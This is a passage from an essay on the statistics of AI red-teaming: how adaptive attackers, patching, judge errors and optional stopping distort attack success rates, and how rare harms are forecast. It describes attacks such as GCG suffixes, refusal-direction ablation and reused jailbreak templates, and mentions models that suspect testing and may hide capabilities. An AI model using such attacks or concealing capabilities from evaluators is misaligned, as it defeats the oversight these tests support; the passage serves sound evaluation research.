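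Even for Gemini, passing the standard means little, because the attempts were far from independent. Participants chose which scenario and which anonymised model to attack, so they could stay with targets where they were succeeding and leave the others. About 50 people also made roughly 88% of the attempts.

Participants also reused attacks that had worked. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Gray Swan found five such families of near-identical attacks. In four, every attack came from a single person, while nine people contributed to the fifth, perhaps because they all knew the same technique. Against three models, successes began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found effective attacks and started reusing them.

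Dziemian nevertheless describes the rate of successes as roughly constant throughout the competition, with no sign of a plateau. A fixed harm rate would produce that pattern, but so would attackers who improve while moving on to harder targets.

The rate also depends on the mix of attacks. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, Gemini failed 45% of the time and Opus 2.5%, each about five times its rate in the competition. The method of attack can even change which model looks safer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the models ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than under attacks spread over a conversation.

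More attempts don't solve this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 60,000 succeeded, about 55 times the number actuaries require for full credibility. The overall success rate was about 3.3%, close to the 3.2% in the later competition. That is probably a coincidence, since the models had changed and the later competition also required that the agent hide what it had done.

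Banning adaptation would make a test easier to analyse but less realistic. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets and defences.

### The average along one attacker's path

Some of the actuaries' mathematics survives adaptation. Let Yᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the probability that it succeeds given everything that has happened so far, including the attacker's decision about what to try. After n attempts, the difference between the actual and predicted number of successes is

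Mₙ = (Y₁ − p₁) + (Y₂ − p₂) + … + (Yₙ − pₙ).

Whatever the attacker has decided, the next term is zero on average, because pᵢ already takes the decision into account. Mathematicians call a running total with this property a martingale. Its terms may depend on one another in complicated ways, but they are uncorrelated, so their variances add up as they would for independent trials:

variance of Mₙ = expected value of [p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)].

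For a rare harm, this is close to the expected number of failures, L, so the standard deviation is about √L, as in the original derivation of 1,082. The bell curve also applies if the sum in square brackets is large and nearly the same whichever path the attacker takes. Under those conditions, about 1,082 expected failures give a 90% chance that the observed rate is within 5% of the average pᵢ.

That average describes one attacker's sequence of attempts. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts that each have a 0.5% chance of success, then thinks of a technique that works 20% of the time and makes 10,000 more attempts with it. The expected number of successes is 2,050, an average rate of 10.25%. The 90% margin of error, calculated from the variance for this sequence, is only about 3% of that rate. But an equally skilled attacker who makes 20,000 attempts on the same model and never thinks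 of the technique would have an average rate of 0.5%.

If half of all attackers find the technique, the average rate over attackers is about 5.4%, which neither attacker would observe. More attempts by either one would measure that attacker's own average more precisely but would give no information about the other's. To estimate the 5.4% to within 5% of its value, a team would need about 890 attackers working separately. This number again comes from (z/k)² × CV², where the CV now measures how much average rates vary between attackers.

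### Three runs of a trained attacker

An experiment with automated attackers shows how much such paths can differ. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. He ran the procedure three times with different random seeds. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defending model once.

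Each of the three runs produced 36,864 attacks during training, and a judging model marked 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% of them as successful. Even the least successful run had nearly 6,400 successes, about six times the number the actuaries' standard requires. If the attacks had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the three rates would typically have differed by a few tenths of a percentage point, but they differed by as much as 16 points. Some of the difference may come from the harmful requests, since each run drew its own set of 96, but a team could not have predicted it from the number of successes. If the spread of these three runs is typical, a team would need about 110 runs to estimate the average rate to within 5%, though three runs are too few to make that figure reliable.

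Tava mainly studied whether the attacks became more alike. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and Tava measured the average distance between attacks written for the same request. By the end, this distance had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its starting level. Over the same period, the share of requests for which the first attack beat the original defender rose from 4% to 85%, from 0% to 58% and from 0% to 77%.

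An attacker that improves this way produces successes faster, but each success reveals less about the defender's other weaknesses. In the last three updates, one broad style of attack accounted for 63% of successes, compared with 14% in the first three.

The size of the decline in variety is uncertain because attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tended to score as more alike even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three runs used the same 26 requests, and he had no comparison group in which the defender stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused the decline.

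He also decided when to stop after looking at the results. He had set a threshold of 0.75 in advance, and none of the six checks at rounds 4 and 8 had fully met his criterion. He ended the experiment at round 12, partly for budget reasons, after measurements late in training had put all three runs clearly below the threshold. The measure could change quickly, and in one run it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Tava acknowledges that his choice of stopping point may make the intervals too optimistic. The direction of the change still seems credible, because even the length-matched intervals at the end were entirely below 1.

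### Counting campaigns

If each attempt depends on earlier ones, the whole campaign is the natural independent unit. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

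A trial is now a campaign with a fixed budget of time or attempts, and a failure is a campaign in which the model does the harmful thing at least once. If campaigns succeed 20% of the time, the full-credibility standard requires

1,082 × 0.8/0.2 ≈ 4,330 campaigns,

of which about 866 would succeed. If each took an expert one working day, the test would take one person nearly 19 years. Relaxing the tolerance from 5% to 30% cuts the requirement to about 120 campaigns, which a large laboratory could manage.

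The 2026 competition is much smaller when counted this way. Even if all 464 participants had attacked the same model without sharing anything, their 464 campaigns would have been enough only to measure a 20% campaign success rate to within about 15% of its true value. The participants actually spread their efforts over 13 models, and most participants made few attempts.

Some evaluators already report results for campaigns. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the cost of breaking a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks they tried. Reporting a cost doesn't require assuming that every attempt had the same chance of success. Even one campaign can be informative, because a successful $300 attack proves that the cheapest possible attack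 costs no more than that. A failed campaign is harder to interpret, since another team might have succeeded with the same budget.

### What a few campaigns can show

Kaur answers the demand for thousands of campaigns by arguing that a team may not need to estimate the success rate. If it only wants to distinguish an unsafe model from an acceptable one, a few campaigns may be enough.

Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. Two failures cut the original odds to 1/81 of their value, and three to 1/729. If testers instead used single prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, they would need about 4,400 clean responses to cut the odds to a ninth.

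This works only if acceptable models usually withstand the campaign. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed attempt would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe only to two-thirds of their previous value. Five such failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but few acceptable ones. If both rates were 90%, the result would provide no information about whether the model is unsafe. To interpret a red team's 90% success rate against unsafe models, a reader therefore also needs its success rate against acceptable ones.

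Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and the real ones are hard to measure. To find the success rate against unsafe models, the team needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. She says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the team would first need to know that a model is acceptable, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

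Small control experiments also leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a team runs ten campaigns against an unsafe control and nine succeed, then runs ten against an acceptable control and one succeeds. The exact one-sided 95% bounds are a lower bound of 61% for the first success rate and an upper bound of 39% for the second. At those rates, one unsuccessful campaign would cut the odds that the tested system is unsafe only to about 65% of their earlier value. Cutting them to a tenth would take six unsuccessful campaigns, compared with two at the observed rates.

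The control must also behave like the model under test. If the new model, unlike the control, recognises the test and hides what it can do, the team will overestimate its chance of exposing an unsafe model. The team also cannot simply multiply the results of campaigns run by people with the same training and tools, because they may all miss a weakness for the same reason.

### Stopping when the results look good

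Tava decided when to end the test by looking at its results, which statisticians call optional stopping. Some stopping rules that depend on results are harmless. In inverse sampling, for example, a team stops after a number of failures chosen in advance, and its calculations allow for that. But an ordinary confidence interval's guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed beforehand, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

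Suppose a developer plans to release a model as soon as the upper end of a 95% interval for its harm rate falls below a limit. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and the developer checks once, the model passes 2.5% of the time. If the developer checks ten times, after equal numbers of independent trials, the model passes at least one check nearly 10% of the time. With unlimited checks, it is certain to pass eventually.

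A confidence sequence prevents this. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines it as an infinite sequence of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously, which at the 95% level means there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The team can therefore check the results after every attempt and stop whenever it likes.

One way to build such a sequence, which Hsu and Shekhar use, imagines a gambler betting against each possible harm rate. For a rate of 1%, the gambler might start with $1 and multiply the money by 2.98 after each successful attack and by 0.98 after each unsuccessful one. If the true rate is 1%, the game is fair, because

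0.01 × 2.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the true rate is 3%, however, the money tends to grow by about 1.3% per attempt and typically reaches $20 after about 230 attempts. At each moment, the 95% confidence sequence contains the rates whose gamblers are still below $20. Gamblers who bet the other way rule out rates that are too high.

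The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) includes an earlier formula by Howard and colleagues. With common choices for that formula's two adjustable constants, 1,082 failures of a rare harm give a 90% margin of about 13% instead of 5%, and reaching 5% takes about 6,800 failures. Chugg and Ramdas's own formula gave narrower intervals in most of their experiments, but it loses efficiency when the data are very lopsided, as they are when failures are rare. At a 1% harm rate, its intervals are eventually about 2.7 times as wide as those of a comparable method that uses the true variance.

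### What a confidence sequence covers

The gambler's game is fair only if every attempt has the same 1% chance of success. With an adaptive attacker, that chance keeps changing. According to *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022), methods designed for a fixed rate then cover only a weighted mixture of the changing rates, with weights that depend on the data. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a simple bound meant to hold whenever it is checked, but it assumes independent outputs from one fixed input. An attacker who rewrites the input after each response breaks that assumption.

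Chugg and Ramdas's method, designed for changing rates, tracks the average of the pᵢ so far. It requires only that each result lie between 0 and 1, which is always true of successes and failures. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) provides a bell-curve version for large samples, under further assumptions. Either method would let a red team monitor an adaptive campaign and stop it at any time. The interval would still describe only the average along that campaign's path. For the attacker who never found the 20% technique, it could be valid without revealing that the technique existed.

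Adaptive testing can measure a fixed quantity if the team controls how tests are chosen. In Hsu and Shekhar's problem, a program picks questions from a fixed benchmark, and each question has its own constant chance of a correct answer. The program may concentrate on the most informative questions, but the probability of picking each one is known. The program can therefore estimate the average over the whole benchmark by giving more weight to answers from questions it was unlikely to pick.

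A red team could do the same with a fixed library of attacks, but not with people who invent attacks as they go, because nobody can list every attack they might have tried or say how likely they were to try it. The gain from choosing adaptively may also be small. Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules.

### Patching between attempts

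A developer may also change the model during the test, such as by fixing each weakness soon after the red team finds it. This is good engineering, but the failures then come from different models. Suppose the developer issues a patch after every ten failures. By the time the red team has 1,082 failures, it has tested 109 versions, none of which has produced more than ten. With ten failures, the margin of error at 90% confidence is about 52%, and the version the developer intends to release may have produced fewer.

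Tava put his defender through this process, retraining it after each round to refuse attacks that had just succeeded. The attacker's median success rate against the current defender still rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. The 12 rounds of training attacks targeted 12 successive versions of the defender, but not the version produced by the final update. The overall success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2% therefore include no attempts on the models that a developer following this procedure would release.

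Tava avoided this problem in his main measurements by scoring the attacker against a frozen copy of the original defender. This measured how much the attacker had improved, but not how well the patches worked. To measure that, he would have had to test the final defender against an attacker that had time to adapt to it. Rerunning the old attacks would only show whether the patches blocked attacks the developer already knew about. If few attacks succeed right after a patch, that may only mean attackers haven't found a way around it yet.

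A confidence sequence that runs through every patch covers the average over all versions. The developer can instead start a new sequence for each version, but each has its own 5% chance of missing the true value. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one sequence misses could be as high as 64% if the errors are independent. A developer who then releases the version with the lowest upper bound is especially likely to choose one whose bound is too low. Dividing the 5% among the 20 versions, so that each sequence has a 0.25% chance of missing, keeps the overall chance at or below 5% but widens every version's interval.

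## The same responses scored by eight evaluators

Confidence sequences and the full-credibility standard both account for chance, but neither corrects for a judge that miscounts failures. An insurer rarely has this problem because its own books record the claims it pays, whereas a red team has to decide whether each response was harmful. If its judge flags harmless responses or misses harmful ones, the ASR converges on the wrong number as trials accumulate.

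Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used the 520 AdvBench prompts to attack two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in two ways. The first attack, GCG, searches automatically for a string of characters that, when added to the prompt, makes the model comply. The second, refusal-direction ablation, removes a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to refusing. This produced 2,080 trials, each consisting of one prompt and one response, and eight automated evaluators from published red-teaming papers scored all of them. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand, without seeing the automated scores, and found 48 harmful.

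| Evaluator | Llama-2 ASR, GCG | Llama-3 ASR, GCG | Missed (of 48 harmful) | False alarms (of 992 harmless) | Llama-3 ASR, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | not labelled |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 83.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 96.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 90.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 65.8% |
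| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 91.3% |

The ablation results show that the full-credibility standard gives little protection here. At a rate of 83%, the usual settings require only about 220 independent prompts, so 520 is more than enough. Seven of the eight evaluators meet the standard, yet their rates range from 83.1% to 97.1% on identical responses. Those two figures cannot both be within 5% of the true rate.

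A judge can also get the right total by accident. The GPT-4o judge with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 GCG responses, as many as the annotator did, but the annotator had labelled 16 of those harmless. The judge also missed 16 harmful responses, so the two kinds of error cancelled, which would not happen for a model with a different harm rate.

### Why the evaluators differed

All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 GCG responses and accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. Overall agreement was high mostly because refusals are easy to recognise.

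Some splits came from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. Other splits came from mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb.

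The ASR also depends on the cutoff for harm. On the 1–5 scale, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3% from the same scores.

The annotator's labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. Someone else could reasonably define "harmful" differently, and Wan and colleagues treat the labels as one explicit reference rather than the truth.

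Published papers often leave this choice unstated. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an ASR, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on whichever model scored the responses.

The choice of evaluator can reverse a comparison. Under GCG, the annotator found little difference between the two models, but the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable and OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable. Only the second difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and it was largely spurious. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, 32 of which contained refusal phrases.

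### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and a judge correctly flags 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 trials there are about 100 harmful responses, and the judge flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured ASR is 1,089 in 100,000, or 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate.

Those 1,089 apparent failures are just enough for full credibility at the usual settings. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.04% to 1.14%. With a million trials, it would narrow to between 1.07% and 1.11%, still far above 0.1%.

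The ASR would also barely reflect a real improvement. If the developer halved the harm rate to 0.05%, the ASR would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is not unusually high. The GPT-4o judge that agreed best with the annotator wrongly flagged eight of 992 harmless responses, or 0.8%. If its error rates stayed the same on a model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, the judge would report a harm rate of about 0.9%.

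Missed failures matter more when no responses are flagged. For 520 prompts with no flagged responses, the 95% upper bound of 0.574% applies only to the rate of *flagged* responses. If the judge flags only 56% of harmful responses, as the HarmBench classifier did by the annotator's labels, the bound on the harm rate is 0.574%/0.56, or about 1%. For OpenAI Moderation, which flagged 27%, it would be about 2.1%.

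### Correcting the rate

A team that knows the judge's error rates can undo their effect. Let p be the harm rate, t the share of harmful responses the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags. The expected ASR, A, is

A = t·p + f(1 − p).

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

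p = (A − f)/(t − f).

In the example, (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) recovers the true 0.1%.

The team has to estimate t and f, though, usually by having people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate when the sample contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses and the test has n trials:

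variance = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

Running more trials shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many responses people have labelled.

For rare harms, the second term makes the correction useless. Suppose the team labels 1,000 harmless responses. It should find about ten false alarms but could easily find twelve. It would then estimate f at 1.2%, which is more than the ASR, so the corrected harm rate would be negative. If it found eight, the corrected rate would be 0.32%, more than three times the true rate.

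The team would need about 13.5 million labelled harmless responses to get within 5% of the true harm rate of 0.1% with 90% probability, even with unlimited trials and a perfectly known t. Dropping the judge and having people label the trials would take fewer labels, about 1.08 million. At a harm rate of 20%, about 220 labelled harmless responses would be enough, so the correction is far more useful for common harms.

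When harms are rare, it is better to have people check every response the judge flags. About 1.2 million trials would produce some 13,000 flagged responses, of which roughly 1,082 would be real failures. The judge's false-alarm rate would then no longer affect the estimate. The team would still have to allow for the failures the judge missed, but about 120 labelled harmful responses would be enough to estimate t to within 5%. Combining that error with the error from counting failures gives a margin of about 7%.

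### A judge that errs differently on different models

Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to estimate t and f once and reuse them for later models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the judge has the same error rates on each model. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors.

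The HarmBench classifier shows that error rates measured on one model can be badly wrong for another. By the annotator's labels, it missed five of 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 but 16 of 26 from Llama-3. All six of its false alarms came from Llama-2. A team that applied the classifier's Llama-2 error rates to Llama-3 would adjust the ASR from 1.9% to 0.9%, moving it further from the annotator's figure of 5.0%. These error rates are imprecise because they come from a few dozen harmful responses, but 14 of the 16 misses on Llama-3 involved misinformation, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the models.

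A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still produce different attack success rates for them when their true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and flags 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%, which gives 60%. They also cite a real example in Claude 2.1, which had a way of responding safely that judges often mistook for compliance, an error that was rare on other models.

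### Deciding what the rate measures

A team can correct a judge's errors only if someone can determine which responses really are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the judge from the success criterion it is supposed to apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. The team can't measure the judge's accuracy until it has stated that criterion. The criterion also has to be sensible. A team could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure how often such responses occur almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

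The team also has to specify the other two parts of its threat model, the population of harmful requests and the conditions of attack. Two teams that specify these differently are estimating different quantities, and more data will only make the difference between their results clearer.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%. But the first figure came from generating 392 responses per prompt and judging only the most promising one, while the second came from a single response per prompt. In a separate test on a smaller Llama 2 model, they sent each harmful prompt unmodified 50 times, at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Much of the first attack's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the number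 of tries.

None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples of harmful behaviour, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

### From test prompts to real use

Kaur argues that even with a perfect judge, a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use unless the evaluator makes some assumption linking the test to real use. Her proof uses a hypothetical model that fails only on a kind of request that is very rare in the test but common in use.

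Suppose a model always fails on requests in one language, which make up one in 10,000 of the prompts a tester might draw but 5% of real requests. A random test of 520 prompts would show no failures 95% of the time, even though the harm rate in use would be at least 5%.

One way to link the test to use is to assume that no kind of request is more than R times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most R times the rate in the test. With R = 10, the 0.574% bound from 520 clean prompts becomes 5.7%. An attacker can make R as large as they like by sending only the requests that work, so this assumption is more plausible for ordinary users.

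Kaur found that benchmark prompts look unlike ordinary users' requests by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries on a similarity score based on word frequencies. But a difference in wording doesn't measure how much the harm rate would change.

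By two other measures, which compare whole collections of prompts, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. That result suggests the two benchmarks sample rather different attacks, though Kaur calls them partly redundant. If the attacks do differ, a clean run on one benchmark would be weak evidence about the other.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseeing recent models is getting harder. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

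It isn't clear that such suspicion makes models look safer than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

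## Forecasting 90,000 queries from 900

Some harms are so rare that a red team may find no failures in 900 queries, even with a perfect judge. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.33%. At that rate, 90,000 queries would produce about 300 failures, but the test result is also consistent with none. The team can learn more from the same 900 queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

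Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the harmful behaviour. Each trial is one query, and its result is a probability instead of a yes or no. Feng and colleagues' beta-binomial model used the same quantity to forecast the results of more attempts on the same prompts, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast how the model would respond to new queries.

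### Why a few queries can hold most of the risk

Suppose 899 of the 900 queries have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the last has 1%. The last query accounts for 92% of the expected failures. A team that sent every query once would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

Real queries can differ by even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely models were to respond harmfully to 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst rewording.

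Jones and colleagues therefore concentrated on the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among all the queries a model receives. They also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. This can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 90,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, at least one failure is almost certain.

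Estimating a small elicitation probability by repeating the query takes thousands of responses. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead wrote one harmful sentence for each topic and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the sentence's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information.

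### A straight line through ten scores

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and one of 50% has a score of 0.37.

Next, the team ranks the scores. Of 900 queries, the highest-scoring one stands for roughly the top 1 in 900 of all such queries, and the tenth for the top 1 in 90. The team plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of these shares and fits a straight line by least squares:

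ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets the share to 1/n and solves for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. It then converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In the table's invented example, the team draws the line through the first two rows and extends it to the other two.

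| Rarity of the query | Base-10 logarithm of p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 900 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 9,000 | −4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 90,000 | −3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. It is roughly the equivalent, for maximums, of the central limit theorem for averages. Under broad conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws approaches one of only three families of curve, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel family, in which queries become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in score.

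The theory doesn't specify how far out the tail has to be before the line is straight enough to use. Scores that follow a bell curve also belong to the Gumbel family, but their tail keeps bending. A line through their 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 values puts the 1-in-100,000 value at 4.62 standard deviations above the mean, but the true value is 4.26. The line also rises without limit, so the method implies that, with enough queries, one of them will succeed on almost every attempt. If a filter prevents that, the forecast will be too high once the number of queries is large enough.

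### How good the forecasts were

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues discarded queries that already contained a key word from the answer, then measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They split the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, used the test sets to forecast the worst-query risk, and checked the forecasts against the deployment sets.

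Of the misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. With at most 100,000 queries per topic, each of the 76 combinations of topic and model allowed only one split into 900 and 90,000 queries, so the 86% is based on fairly few cases.

Across all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 and deployment sizes from 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of those misses may not have mattered, because the chance that a model produces one exact sentence is often tiny, and forecasting 10⁻¹⁵ when the truth is 10⁻¹¹ would not change any decision.

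For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Its forecasts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts. For a safety test, it is better to forecast too high than too low, but about a third of the straight-line forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

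In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues dropped the fixed sentence. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries per topic and counted how many contained the key word. In some splits, no test query produced the key word more than half the time, but some deployment query did. The forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of those splits. This version is closer to what a red team wants to know, but testing 1,000 queries would take 100,000 responses, nearly as many as the full-credibility standard requires for a 1% harm rate.

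### What the forecast takes for granted

The simulated attackers did not adapt their queries to earlier responses. A fixed prompt generated all the queries for a topic. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the two sets differed only in size. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could get a realistic sample from past queries or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when test and deployment queries come from different sources.

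*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which addresses that mismatch more directly by testing a model in contexts like those in which it will be used. The simulation still estimates rates by direct observation, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) notes that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

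The largest deployments in the experiments were a thousand times the size of the test, but popular models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale. The tested models were all from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication on the largest models of 2026.

### Later tests

The most thorough later test is on smaller open models. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measured the probability that six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, would begin a response with an offensive word. It used 85,601 real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true worst-query risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

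Those forecasts used only 44 test prompts, so they were harder than forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. But more prompts might not have fixed the problem. For the same kind of score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast for a deployment ten times the size of the test was too low with 1,000 test prompts and slightly too high with 5,000, so a team could not correct for the error with a standard safety margin.

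Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to three sources. Noise in the top scores usually pushes the forecast up. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. The third source, which I think is the hardest to deal with, is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks.

 

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works on the model. A test of 900 queries will contain no such query 91% of the time, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. When the test misses these queries, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and no line fitted through them can reveal the trick.

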